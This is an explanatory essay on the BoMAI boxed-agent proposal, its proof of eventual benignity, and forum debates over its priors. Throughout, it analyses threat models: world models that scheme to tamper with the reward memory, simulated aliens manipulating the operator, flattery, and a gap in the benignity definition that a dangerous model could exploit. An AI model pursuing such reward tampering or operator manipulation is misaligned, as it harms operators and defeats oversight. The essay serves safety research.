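A world model is benign if it models some feature F such that no outside-world feature is both a causal descendant of the actions of episode i and a causal ancestor of F(i, j). The operator's typed number meets this condition. In episode 5, the number may depend on the news the operator read that morning, which may depend on what the agent said in episode 4, but the news does not depend on the actions of episode 5. The content of the memory cell just before the next action fails the condition at the last step of an episode.

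A model also counts as non-benign if its rewards match no feature. Because the match has to be exact, a harmless but slightly inaccurate model might count as non-benign too. Cohen and colleagues assume that the real world has well-defined states. They admit that making proper timing mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but they only need it to be possible in principle. The proof of benignity is therefore rigorous but uses terms that are partly informal.

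### The Space Requirements Assumption

The assumption concerns only models that predict extremely well. A world model is ε-accurate on-policy from episode i if its probability for any event in the agent's entire future differs from the true probability by at most ε, given the history so far and the agent's policy. In symbols,

d( P_μ(· | h), P_ν(· | h) ) ≤ ε,

where h is the history before episode i, P_μ and P_ν are the true model's and the model ν's probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two over all events.

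This standard is very strict because "any event" includes long-run averages. If a model gives a fair coin a 50.1% chance of heads on every toss, its error on a single toss is tiny. But over enough tosses, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the share of heads staying above 50.05%, while the true probability is close to 0. The distance is therefore close to 1, so the model does not count as accurate.

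The Space Requirements Assumption is that, if ε is small enough, then with probability 1, for every episode i, any world model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy from episode i has a larger Space than μ. In other words, a dangerous model needs more memory than the true model to predict the agent's future almost perfectly.

The reasoning behind the assumption is that an accurate model must track the room anyway, so also tracking the outside world should take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues do not derive the assumption from anything more basic, and the only data they offer for it come from a small survey of game-playing programs.

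### Lemma 4: large models lose in the long run

Lemma 4 shows that a small β probably excludes models larger than μ. For any chance of failure the designers will accept, there is a β so small that, with at least the remaining probability, the most probable model has no larger Space than μ in any episode after some point. As a formula,

lim (β → 0) inf (over π) P[ from some episode on, Space(ν̂) ≤ Space(μ) ] = 1,

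where ν̂ is the most probable model at the start of an episode, and the infimum, inf, takes the worst case over all policies π. A single β has to work for every policy, because changing β changes how BoMAI acts and therefore what data it sees.

The proof has four steps:

1. Call a model large if its Space exceeds that of μ. Let W be the total prior weight of all large models, and let ρ be their average, weighted by their priors. The average is itself a forecast, so one can treat it as a single model with prior weight W.
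2. Suppose a large model is the most probable one after history h. Then its prior weight times its probability for h is at least w(μ) · μ(h). Since this product is one of the terms that make up W · ρ(h), the whole sum is at least as big: W · ρ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h). The ratio ρ(h)/μ(h) is therefore at least c, where c = w(μ)/W.
3. If the data come from μ, the ratio ρ(h)/μ(h) is at or above c infinitely often with a probability of at most 1/c.
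4. As β shrinks toward zero, c grows without limit, so the probability that large models keep returning to the lead shrinks to zero.

The second and fourth steps depend on prior support, because if w(μ) were zero, c would also be zero and the bound would be vacuous.

The third step is a lemma that *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves for any two probability forecasts. When μ is true, the ratio of the probability ρ gives the data to the probability μ gives it behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds. The ratio is above 1 on some histories and below 1 on others, but its average never exceeds 1. With probability 1 it converges to a limit, and the average of that limit is also at most 1. The limit is therefore c or more with probability at most 1/c, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

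The proof combines the large models into one average so that it covers all of them at once. There are infinitely many, so even if each took the lead only once, there could still be infinitely many times when a large model is in the lead.

The fourth step works because every large model has a higher power of β in its weight than μ does, so W shrinks faster than w(μ). The earlier of the two papers by Cohen and colleagues has a simpler prior, which shows how small β must be. There, Space is just ℓ, and a model's weight is proportional to q · β^ℓ, where q is a share that depends only on the machine. Adding up the weights of all large models gives

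1/c = W / w(μ) = β / ((1 − β) · q),

with q now standing for the true model's share. If q is 2⁻⁵⁰ and β is 2⁻⁵⁷, the chance of failure is at most about 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. If β is 2⁻⁴⁰, the formula gives 1,024, which is no limit on a probability at all. For each extra bit of complexity in the true model's program, the designers have to halve β to keep the same guarantee. The full formula may require an even smaller β, because with log₂ S in it two models can differ by less than one cell. A larger β might still work in practice, but the lemma would not cover it.

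### Theorem 5: eventual benignity

Theorem 5 says that the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some point tends to 1 as β tends to 0:

lim (β → 0) P[ from some episode on, ν̂ is benign ] = 1.

The proof combines three facts about the agent's future:

- From some episode on, the most probable model is always ε-accurate on-policy. This happens with probability 1, by Hutter's main theorem, which requires prior support.
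- Every non-benign model that is ε-accurate on-policy needs more memory than μ. This holds with probability 1, by the Space Requirements Assumption, which also fixes how small ε has to be.
- From some episode on, the most probable model never needs more memory than μ. This has a probability of at least 1 − 1/c, by Lemma 4.

Suppose all three facts hold, but the most probable model is non-benign in infinitely many episodes. Some of those episodes come late enough for the first and third facts to apply. In any such episode, the model is ε-accurate by the first fact, so by the second it needs more memory than μ, which contradicts the third. The most probable model can therefore be non-benign only finitely often. Since the first two facts hold with probability 1, the chance of failure comes entirely from Lemma 4 and is at most 1/c.

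Theorem 5 guarantees that, after some episode, every model BoMAI switches to is benign, but it does not specify when that episode occurs. The guarantee does not require BoMAI to settle on one model. Hutter gives examples in which the most probable model switches back and forth forever while the predictions still converge.

If the model is benign, the informal argument about the sealed room holds inside the model as well as in reality. The agent maximizes a feature that its current actions cannot affect through the outside world, so it has no reason to seek influence there. The theorem still assumes that nobody tampers with the computer running the algorithm.

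The argument also depends on BoMAI planning with a single model. In a Bayes mixture, a non-benign model that predicts as well as the true one would keep its share of the weight forever. Suppose that share is 1%, and the model predicts that a scheme to alter the memory cell will raise reward by 5 points, while the benign models predict that it will lower reward by 0.02 points. The expected gain under the mixture is 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03 points, so an agent that planned with the mixture would adopt the scheme. An agent that plans with the most probable model would not, as long as that model is benign.

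In theory, a single machine could reintroduce a mixture. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen warned that a prior favoring machines with few states might favor a universal machine, one that reads a random program from its noise tape and runs it. Such a machine averages over all programs, much as a mixture does. The final prior does favor few states, but it also penalizes memory use, and a universal machine has to use the bounded tape to store its program during an episode. A program with a million states would take up millions of cells, whereas for a machine with those states built in, the prior counts only log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20.

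### What a small β costs

The memory penalty lowers the weight of every model that needs more memory, including models that need it to predict better. Suppose one model of the operator is crude and another is accurate but needs a million more cells. With β at 2⁻¹⁰, each extra cell divides a model's weight by 2¹⁰, so the accurate model's prior weight is lower by a factor of about 2^10,000,000. It becomes the more probable of the two only after it has given the data more probability than the crude model has by that same factor. With the β of 2⁻⁵⁷ from the example above, the factor is about 2^57,000,000.

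How long that takes depends on how much better the accurate model predicts. If it gains 1,000 bits on the crude model in every episode, it gains ten million bits in 10,000 episodes, or 500 days at 20 episodes a day. If it gains one bit per episode, the same total takes about 1,400 years. Early improvements may come fairly quickly, because a crude model gets much of the operator's text wrong. Later refinements bring smaller gains and take longer to offset their memory penalty.

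The memory penalty delays learning but does not prevent it. It lowers a model's prior weight only once, while any advantage in accuracy keeps adding up, so a more accurate model eventually outweighs a less accurate one for any constant β above zero. When two models predict equally well, the penalty permanently favors the one that uses less memory.

But the delay can be enormous, because a small β also shrinks w(μ). If modelling the room takes a billion cells and β is 2⁻¹⁰, w(μ) is around 2^−10,000,000,000. Theorem 1's limit on exploration includes the factor 1/w(μ), which has about three billion digits.

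The limits on prediction errors have the same problem. For forecasts h steps ahead, Hutter's limit on the expected total error is 21 · h / w(μ) for the most probable model and h · ln(1/w(μ)) for the mixture. With the example's w(μ), the mixture's limit is about 7 billion times h, while the limit for the most probable model again has about three billion digits. These limits are worst cases, and real learning could be much faster. Planning with a single model allows the benignity proof to work, but BoMAI loses the mixture's much better guarantee as a result.

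### Why memory and not time

The memory penalty is a relative of the speed prior, which penalizes slow programs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* proposes the principle behind it: the total prior weight of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a direct version, which gives a data sequence x the weight

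S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x),

summed over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of the program in bits and t(p, x) is the time it takes. A program that takes 1,024 times as long loses a factor of 1,024, as much as if it were 10 bits longer.

This formula penalizes running time less heavily than BoMAI's penalizes memory. A million times more running time adds about 20 bits to the penalty, whereas a million more cells add a million bits even at β = 1/2. However, t counts the whole running time, so the speed penalty grows as the sequence gets longer, while BoMAI's penalty is fixed from the start.

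The two priors also have different purposes. Speed priors make universal prediction computable, though not practical. Filan and colleagues show that theirs takes at most doubly exponential time to compute and cannot be computed in polynomial time. They also prove that it learns well if the true probabilities are easy enough to estimate. On a predictable sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, it makes only a logarithmic number of errors. BoMAI's prior only penalizes representing the outside world while an episode is running. It does not make prediction computable, since its machines have unlimited time and memory between episodes.

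Cohen and colleagues first tried a penalty on time, limiting how many steps a machine could compute per episode. The dangerous model in that version simulates the world until a year after each step and outputs the reward that the computer's memory then holds. This need not be slow, because the model can reuse the simulated events for its later predictions. It can keep one simulation running a year ahead as long as it predicts the agent's actions correctly, and has to rewind and rerun it only when a prediction is wrong.

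Cohen and colleagues added random events that the model could not guess, so that it would have to rewind often. After each episode, the operator went into an antechamber and, with some fixed probability, had to take a drug that causes amnesia before leaving. They chose amnesia because a model could skip the rewinding only if it made no difference whether the operator forgot the episode, and such a model could not be tracking the information the operator carried out of the room. The memory penalty made the antechamber unnecessary.

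In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano pointed out another weakness in the prior. At that time, it penalized a machine's running time but not the time needed to produce the machine's description. A short program could therefore run for a very long time and output a huge machine with every answer for the first N episodes already stored in a table. Christiano estimated that the intended model of physics needs at least 10¹⁵ steps. With β at 0.999, this reduces the model's prior weight by a factor of about e^(10¹²), a penalty of more than a trillion bits. The machine with the table avoids most of that penalty and needs only the few extra bits it takes to describe N.

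By this estimate, the intended model would win only when N was too large for any trillion-bit program to describe, which is far beyond any real agent's lifetime. Until then, the speed penalty would not make the agent safer. Cohen conceded the point and changed the prior to count the machine's states instead of the length of its description. In the final version, a machine with a large table is penalized for either the states or the bounded-tape cells it uses to store the table, since it cannot look anything up on the unbounded tape during an episode.

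## Do dangerous world models need more memory?

The proof of eventual benignity fails if even one dangerous model can predict the agent's future almost perfectly with no more memory than the true model needs. The Space Requirements Assumption rules this out. Cohen and colleagues offer some data in its favor, mostly to show that it can be tested, and do not claim to prove it.

### Ten environments from a leaderboard

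The data come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for learning agents, whose users posted their results on a public leaderboard. Cohen and colleagues consulted the leaderboard on 3 September 2019 and considered only agents that performed above the median and used a neural network. For each environment, they picked the agent with the least memory, which they measured by the width of the network's widest hidden layer. They measured the size of an environment by its state dimension, the number of values that describe its condition at one moment. They left out environments where the agent sees raw pixels, because this measure breaks down there. Several other environments had no qualifying agent, which left ten:

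| Environment | State dimension | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1600 |

Larger environments tend to have wider networks. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, where 1 would mean that both rank the environments in the same order. There are exceptions, such as the pendulum, which has a higher dimension than the mountain car but a narrower network. The two BipedalWalker environments have the same dimension, but the harder one's network is four times as wide, so width probably reflects the task's difficulty as well as the environment's size.

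Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence for the assumption. Programmers choose the width of a network, often without looking for the smallest width that works. Width also differs from memory as the proof defines it, which is the information a model keeps from one step to the next. Judging by the code listed in the paper, at least five of the ten agents are not world models, because they use model-free methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn what to do without learning to predict the environment. Performing above the median is also a far lower standard than predicting an entire future almost perfectly.

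The table also compares agents in different environments, while the assumption is about two models of the same environment that agree on nearly everything that happens but differ in where they locate reward. The assumption covers every sufficiently accurate non-benign model, so a single small one would refute it, and a trend across ten environments cannot show that no such model exists.

Cohen and colleagues propose testing whether an environment takes more memory to model than another that it strictly contains. For example, one could compare a simulated room with the same room plus the street outside. They found no existing data on this. They also suggest looking for other reasonable assumptions that would imply this one.

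The proposed test would be closer to the assumption, but its model would have to predict both the room and the street. A dangerous world model only has to predict what the operator types, so a short summary of the street might be enough.

### How the prior changed

The memory penalty replaced earlier designs. Cohen had invited criticism of those designs in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, offering cash prizes for the best comments. The first version gave a model less weight the more computation steps it used per episode and the larger its K(s), the length of the shortest program that prints a description s of its Turing machine.

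The proof then replaced the Space Requirements Assumption with two others. One, Useless Computation, was that the dangerous model wasted some work when it simulated the future and then had to rewind, so a faster program could make the same predictions.

Commenters doubted that the work would be wasted. One pointed out that simulating what the operator does after leaving the room could help a model represent the operator's mind, and so predict the rewards. David Krueger won a prize for the related point that operators think about the future when they decide what to type, so a model that simulates their thoughts could reuse the result when it simulates the future. Cohen granted that some of the work might be useful, but his argument only required it to be less than perfectly useful. He did not expect an operator to imagine everything outside the room that matters for later episodes.

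Krueger's point applies to memory too. If an accurate model of the operator must already contain the operator's picture of the outside world, then a model that also tracks the outside world can reuse part of that memory. It may need much less extra memory than a separate model of the outside world would.

The other assumption, first called Natural Prior, tied the simplicity of a program to the simplicity of its description in English. A commenter named it No Grue, after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". A world model has the same defect if it is right about everything that has happened but behaves strangely on events that have not.

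The commenter suspected that no programming language satisfies the assumption. Cohen replied that one could construct a universal machine that satisfies it by translating each program into English and working from the translation.

In the May 2019 revision, Cohen and colleagues strengthened Useless Computation, adopted the name No Grue and replaced K(s) with the number of states in the machine. By the February 2020 conference version, they had dropped the time penalty and both assumptions. They counted only the bounded tape as Space in that version, and added the term log₂ S in the 2021 journal version.

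### Three objections about aliens and shortcuts

Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an objection to the time penalty. The real world is quantum-mechanical, and the known ways of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers take exponential time, so the penalty would give the true model a tiny weight. Dai suggested that a program simulating an alien superintelligence might rank higher. The alien would invent fast ways to predict the operator, and would eventually use its predictions to make BoMAI print something that takes over the operator's mind.

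Cohen's reply compared two programs. Program A is just the aliens' shortcut. Program B simulates the aliens, who run the shortcut and eventually betray the agent. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and should lose to A.

Dai answered that B may be much shorter than A. Writing out the shortcut could take many bits, whereas B only has to specify a simple universe where someone has a reason to invent the shortcut. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem along the way would be far longer. If the time penalty is mild enough for the true model to win within a reasonable time, B's extra running time hardly matters.

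Cohen expected good shortcuts to have short descriptions of their own. He was also 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated universe would slow a program down severely. The opposing side argued that a machine could have the shortcut's innermost loop built in, which would recover most of the lost speed. The two sides did not reach agreement.

Paul Christiano won $90 for his objection to K(s), that a short program could print a huge machine with its answers already stored. Cohen then estimated a one in five chance that alien planners would dominate the prior at some finite time, and conceded because he considered that very high. He proposed penalizing the time it takes to print the machine's description, but later settled on the number of states.

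Christiano won another $35 for arguing that aliens can turn a simple model into a fast one. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, while a fast approximation takes 100,000. A prior that favors short and fast programs penalizes a direct description of the approximation for all 100,000 bits. But aliens who know the laws can work out the approximation by reasoning. Even if describing the aliens takes another 5,000 bits, the program containing them is 94,000 bits shorter.

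Cohen replied that this does not require aliens. A program could contain the laws of physics and a mechanical search for the best fast approximation, and be only slightly longer than the laws themselves. Christiano objected that a search through all possibilities is far too slow to do well under a time penalty. He asked for a search method that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on speed or length. Cohen thought that a powerful heuristic search might work, but had no particular one in mind.

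The published prior counts states and tape cells, which answers the objection to K(s). It also has no time penalty, even during an episode, so the premise of Dai's objection no longer holds. A classical machine with unlimited time can simulate a quantum system without exponential memory, so the prior no longer penalizes the true model for being quantum-mechanical. A program with aliens in it might still be shorter than a direct model of our world, but that is a problem for the universal prior in general.

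Christiano's argument about approximations applies to memory too. Simulating the operator and the room particle by particle would take an enormous number of cells, so approximations that save memory now earn a large reward, as those that save time did before. But Cohen's reply is also stronger here, because an exhaustive search carries no penalty if the machine runs it between episodes.

### Free computation between episodes

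The argument for benignity may have a gap because there is no penalty between episodes. Participants in the forum debate discussed the time penalty but not this gap, so the following is an independent analysis of the published definitions, not a result from the papers.

Consider a short program that uses the unbounded tape to simulate a universe with intelligent beings:

1. Between episodes, the beings study the agent's history and deliberate for as long as they like.
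2. They design a compact predictor for the next episode, and the program copies it onto the bounded tape.
3. During the episode, only the predictor runs.
4. After the episode, the simulation resumes, and the beings design the next predictor.

The beings and their universe take up no bounded cells, so they add only a few bits to the program's Space, for its extra internal states. The question is whether their predictor must use more memory than μ.

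Intelligence alone gives it no advantage. A mechanical program could use the same unpenalized computing time to list every predictor that fits in the available cells, compare each one with a full simulation of physics, and copy the best. No being could design a more accurate predictor that fits in those cells. The lemma about large models also allows μ to be any perfectly accurate model, so the comparison can use the one with the least Space. If that model's program were very long, β would have to be smaller, but the proof would still work.

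The dangerous predictor, however, needs to be accurate only for texts that the agent or the mentor produces, while μ must be accurate for every text the agent could print. Late in the forum thread, a commenter described a model that exploits this difference. It predicts correctly for anything the mentor might do and for the one action it steers the agent toward, and it assigns every other action a reward of zero without computing what that action would lead to.

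Cohen replied that the Useless Computation assumption rules out the model if it chooses its favored action by the action's effects on the outside world, and that the model is benign otherwise. The commenter accepted this. But Useless Computation is no longer part of the proof, and a saving in memory counts directly against the assumption that replaced it.

This could save a lot of memory. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each text can have up to 1,000 eight-bit characters, and the screen keeps earlier texts visible. The agent could fill the first nine texts with random characters and then ask the operator to type one of them back. To predict this case correctly, μ must store 72,000 bits, because its machine cannot move back along the action tape to reread them. A model that predicts zero reward from the first meaningless text onward does not need to store those bits. Ordinary English is far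 more predictable than random characters, so the remaining conversations take less memory.

Suppose this saves 50,000 cells and the beings' instructions about which answers to reward take 5,000. The dangerous model then needs 45,000 fewer cells than μ. With β at 2⁻¹⁰, the memory penalty multiplies its weight relative to μ's by 2^450,000, so the penalty favors the model it was supposed to exclude. If every conversation needs the same amount of memory, the dangerous model saves none, and its extra instructions lower its weight relative to μ's, as Cohen and colleagues intended.

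### A gap in the definition of benign

The beings' model may even count as benign. Before the episode starts, they list the answers to reward, using forecasts of how each answer would affect the outside world. During the episode, the model's reward matches a feature such as "the number the operator types if the answer is on the list, and otherwise zero". Nothing the agent causes outside can affect this feature, so the model meets the formal definition of benign. Yet its predictions lead the agent to choose answers that serve the beings' plans for the outside world. The Space Requirements Assumption does not apply to this model, and Theorem 5 does not exclude it.

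Taken literally, the definition counts even more models as benign, because it accepts any feature whose probabilities match the model's reward. Suppose a model takes its reward from the memory cell and predicts a 90% chance of full reward after a certain persuasive text. One could define another feature that, whenever the computer's log contains that text, uses heat noise in the room's walls to equal 1 with 90% probability. This feature lies entirely inside the room and gives the same probabilities, so the model counts as benign.

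The same trick works for every model, provided that the room contains enough noise and a record of the actions. Every model would then be benign, and the assumption would be trivially true. Cohen and colleagues clearly have more natural features in mind. The original draft seems to have restricted features in this way, though the published definition does not. When a commenter on the draft worried that there are features arbitrarily close to any given one, Cohen replied that there are only finitely many short English sentences.

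A repaired definition would have to exclude contrived features and cover models that steer the agent by forecasts made in advance. One could then try to prove that every accurate non-benign model needs more Space than the smallest perfect model, or look for a counterexample.

Researchers might be able to test this in very small worlds. They could simulate a room and an outside world with a few dozen states between them, list all machines in order of Space, and see whether an accurate dangerous model appears before the first perfect one. The test would have to allow unrestricted computation between episodes and judge accuracy only on actions that the agent or mentor takes. Cohen and colleagues propose comparing nested environments, but that comparison does not by itself include either condition.

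Penalizing the work between episodes would not easily fix this, because the true model has to simulate the outside world during that time and would lose weight too. A penalty on running time would also bring back the objections by Dai and Christiano that the published prior avoids.

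## What a guarantee in the limit leaves open

If the Space Requirements Assumption holds, Theorem 5 implies that, with high probability, there is an episode after which every model BoMAI plans with is benign. Cohen and colleagues give no bound on when that episode comes. It depends on the history, so it can differ between two runs of the same agent in the same room.

If the guarantee holds with 99% probability, then for some fixed number N, the agent has at least a 98% probability of being benign from episode N onward. But the proof gives no way to calculate N. The operator also could not tell when the agent had become benign, because a benign model and a dangerous one can make the same predictions about everything that actually happens.

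The theorem doesn't cover earlier episodes. If the agent talked its operator into something disastrous and irreversible in episode 40, the theorem could still be true, and every model from episode 5,000 onward could still be benign. If the disaster also destroyed the computer, the agent would never reach episode 5,000.

Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, after another commenter pointed out that the theorem is consistent with simulated aliens "causing trouble any finite number of times". Dai asked for a concrete bound on how long the agent would take to become benign, and Cohen had none. The draft suggested that, throughout the agent's lifetime, everything was "conspiring to make the agent benign". Dai replied that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control the agent before it became benign. Cohen agreed, but did not think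 they would control it. He also acknowledged that the draft relied on nothing terrible happening first and did not say so. He suspects that BoMAI is benign for its whole life, but put "asymptotically" in the title because he has proved only the asymptotic result.

### Would the limit have been enough?

Paul Christiano asked why the proof needed any special treatment of memory. Whenever the most probable model disagrees with the intended model's prediction of something that then happens, the most probable model loses weight on average. This can happen only finitely often, and after the last time, the agent no longer acts on false beliefs about its reward, even without a memory penalty.

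Cohen replied that the model that takes its reward from the memory cell need not lose any weight, because it agrees with the intended model as long as nobody tampers with the cell. Christiano accepted this but said it didn't matter, because to act on the incentive, the agent must carry out a plan whose results the two models predict differently, and the result then counts against the wrong one. He conceded that a bad model could also do harm by making good plans look worthless, so that the agent never tries them. But if the bad model is wrong about what the mentor does when exploring, the mentor's episodes will eventually provide evidence against it.

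Cohen then explained that he had wanted the agent to become benign without having to behave dangerously first. He said Christiano's approach relied on trial and error with unsafe policies. Cohen's own proof showed that the model's off-policy predictions would be corrected without anyone having to test them.

Suppose the memory-cell model starts with 2⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended model and gives each tampering scheme a 90% chance of success, while the intended model predicts failure. Each failed attempt to have somebody tamper with the computer then divides that lead by 10, so the intended model takes over after 151 failures. With a strong enough memory penalty, the intended model starts ahead and no failed attempts are needed.

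Christiano's argument also depends on the attempts failing. If one succeeds, the agent reads the altered reward from the cell, as the memory-cell model predicted, and the intended model loses weight instead. Christiano acknowledged that he was assuming, as the theorem does, that the computer's memory stays intact.

His argument therefore gives nearly the same guarantee about the agent's conduct in the limit, but a weaker one about its model. Without the memory penalty, the most probable model could remain non-benign forever, as long as no tampering scheme ever looked worthwhile. Theorem 5 rules this out. The penalty is valuable mainly for what it may prevent before the limit, which the theorem does not measure.

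Christiano doubted that the penalty achieved even this, because many other things could cause the same kind of trouble as memory. The structure of the proof supports him. The Space Requirements Assumption covers only models that are already almost perfectly accurate about the agent's future, which excludes a manipulative model that will make one decisive false prediction. The proof removes such a model only through Hutter's convergence theorem, which relies on models losing weight when they make errors. For these models, Cohen's proof therefore depends on trial and error as much as Christiano's does.

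### Before the agent is benign

Early exits give an informal reason for optimism, but they don't rule out the memory-cell model. Because of the door rule, a few early exits could teach the agent that an open door means no more reward, long before it had a good model of the outside world. An agent that expects no reward after the door opens has little reason to care what the operator does outside. But the memory-cell model fits those exits equally well, because it also predicts that the cells hold zeros when nobody alters them, and it still predicts that altering them would produce reward.

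As another precaution, Cohen suggested letting the mentor run the first E episodes. In the draft's proof, the agent became benign at the later of two episodes, i′ and i″. By i′, the prior had ruled out the simple memory-based models, and by i″, the most probable model was accurate about the agent's own future. If E is larger than i′, the mentor is in charge for as long as one of those memory-based models might be the most probable.

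The same method does not work for i″, because raising E raises i″ too. The mentor's episodes show what follows from the mentor's actions, but the agent may plan different ones. Suppose the mentor runs 1,000 episodes and never flatters the operator. A model can be right about all 1,000 and still greatly overestimate the reward for flattery. In episode 1,001, the agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may well be flattery, and begins to discover the error only then. If the mentor runs 10,000 episodes, the agent doesn't begin to discover the error until after the 10,000th.

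The designers would not know i′ either, so they could not tell whether their E was large enough. If it was, Cohen said, the agent would be benign when it first took control but might then go through a period when it was not. During that period it could be dangerous only by being confused, like a self-driving car. He could not think of a model that was both dangerous and likely to lead at that stage, but he put little weight on this because it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell model.

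The comparison with a car applies to accidental errors. A manipulative model errs when doing so serves its purposes, and the end of the mentor's phase is an obvious candidate because the agent's own plans then start to determine what happens.

Cohen also argued that the wait might be shorter than the formal analysis suggests. He reasoned that for an agent limited to k steps of computation, the best predictions computable in k steps are effectively the true probabilities. The theorems should therefore hold with these predictions in place of the true model, and the agent would reach them much sooner. He called the argument "shady" and added that if it failed, an agent with a safe penalty would be useless but not dangerous.

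The proof does not carry over directly to the approximation. Lemma 4 limits how much a rival model can gain on the model that generates the data. The approximation does not generate the real data, so a rival could keep gaining on it indefinitely.

### What the error bounds say about time

The bounds on total prediction error give some idea of how long the wait could be. Suppose the true model's prior weight, T, is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Ignoring constants, the Bayes mixture's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/T, so it is on the order of 100. The bound for the most probable model is proportional to 1/T, so it is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At 20 episodes a day, an agent that made one error in every episode would take more than 10²⁶ years to reach the larger bound.

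Even the mixture's bound does not determine when the errors will occur. A bound of 100 bits allows about eleven errors of 9 bits each, the size of the manipulative error in the earlier example. The bound is the same whether those errors fall on trivial questions or on the eleven most important decisions. Eleven errors spread at random over a million episodes would almost certainly miss any particular episode, but a manipulative model does not err at random.

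### Traps

A guarantee that covers the time before the limit has to account for what the agent loses while it learns. The usual measure is regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected from the start minus the reward the agent collects. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

No such guarantee is possible in general. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b even once leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, a and b swap roles. An agent that cannot tell which world it is in must choose its first action blindly, so in at least one of the two worlds it enters the trap with a probability of at least one half. Over a million steps in that world, it loses about 500,000 points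 or more on average. The class of all computable world models contains both worlds, so no agent that starts without further knowledge or help can have low regret in every world in the class.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible, or by judging the agent only from its current position. The latter standard, called asymptotic optimality, requires an agent's expected future reward to approach the best still available given its history. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because nothing it could do would be better.

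Meeting the standard can even guarantee disaster for the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that meet it in every computable environment, and assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever. It proves that, with probability 1, any event one can name either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which means here that it no longer gets any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, such incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability.

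The reason is that such an agent can never stop exploring. However long its history, some computable environment fits all of it and gives nearly maximal reward for a course of action the agent has neglected. To do well in that environment too, the agent has to try that course of action and keep trying it whenever the situation recurs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

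The theorem does not apply to BoMAI, which is guaranteed only to match its mentor and leaves exploration to that mentor. The same paper presents Mentee, an agent whose deferral rule and reward guarantees resemble BoMAI's. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor. Leaving exploration to a person means the agent no longer has to try everything, but these guarantees still concern only the limit.

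### Bounds for learners that ask for help

In the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen asks whether anything stronger than safety in the limit is possible. He imagines an agent that correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Some series of observations would convince even this agent that everyone was better off dead, and there is a tiny probability that cosmic rays could flip the bits in its memory to produce such a series. So no agent of this kind is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, the share of flipped bits settles near its true rate, which is very low, and a competent learner should be able to handle that.

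Cohen is willing to take that risk himself. The argument rules out only certainty, so it still allows a guarantee that the agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with a probability of, say, 99.9999%. The pessimistic agent's main theorem has this form. One commenter expected that the probability of poor performance by a given time could be bounded in simple environments, though probably not in general ones.

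Kosoy had already obtained a bound for simple environments by letting the agent delegate actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At intervals, it picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent delegates if any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action. It drops a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold.

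In the example with two worlds, for each action there is a world where the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates its first move. If the advisor takes a, the agent rules out the world where a leads to the trap, and from then on it can safely take a by itself. The rule also makes it hard for one false hypothesis to lead the agent into a trap, because as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the agent won't by itself take any action that the advisor would avoid.

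Kosoy proves a bound for agents that discount future reward by a constant factor, which gives them an effective planning horizon of H steps. Their regret is at most on the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is at most on the order of H^(1/4). For a horizon of a hundred million steps, these bounds are about a million steps' worth of reward and about a hundred delegations, ignoring constant factors. Regret counts from the start, so it includes the full loss from an early fall into a trap. If the best policy earns full reward and the agent's regret is 1% of that, the probability of falling into a trap at the outset and losing everything is at most about 1%.

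The regret bound includes a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which is about 32,000 for a thousand hypotheses. Offsetting this factor requires a horizon 10¹⁸ times as long. The bound also requires a finite number of states and actions, and the designers have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

In the discussion of Cohen's post, a defender of the method said the advisor could be allowed a small probability of losing long-term value, and expected the results to extend to richer environments. One suggested condition was that the advisor should always be able to return to the best path. Another participant objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The defender answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no irreversible consequences of great importance, so the condition could hold approximately. The strength of the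 guarantee would then depend on how closely the condition holds.

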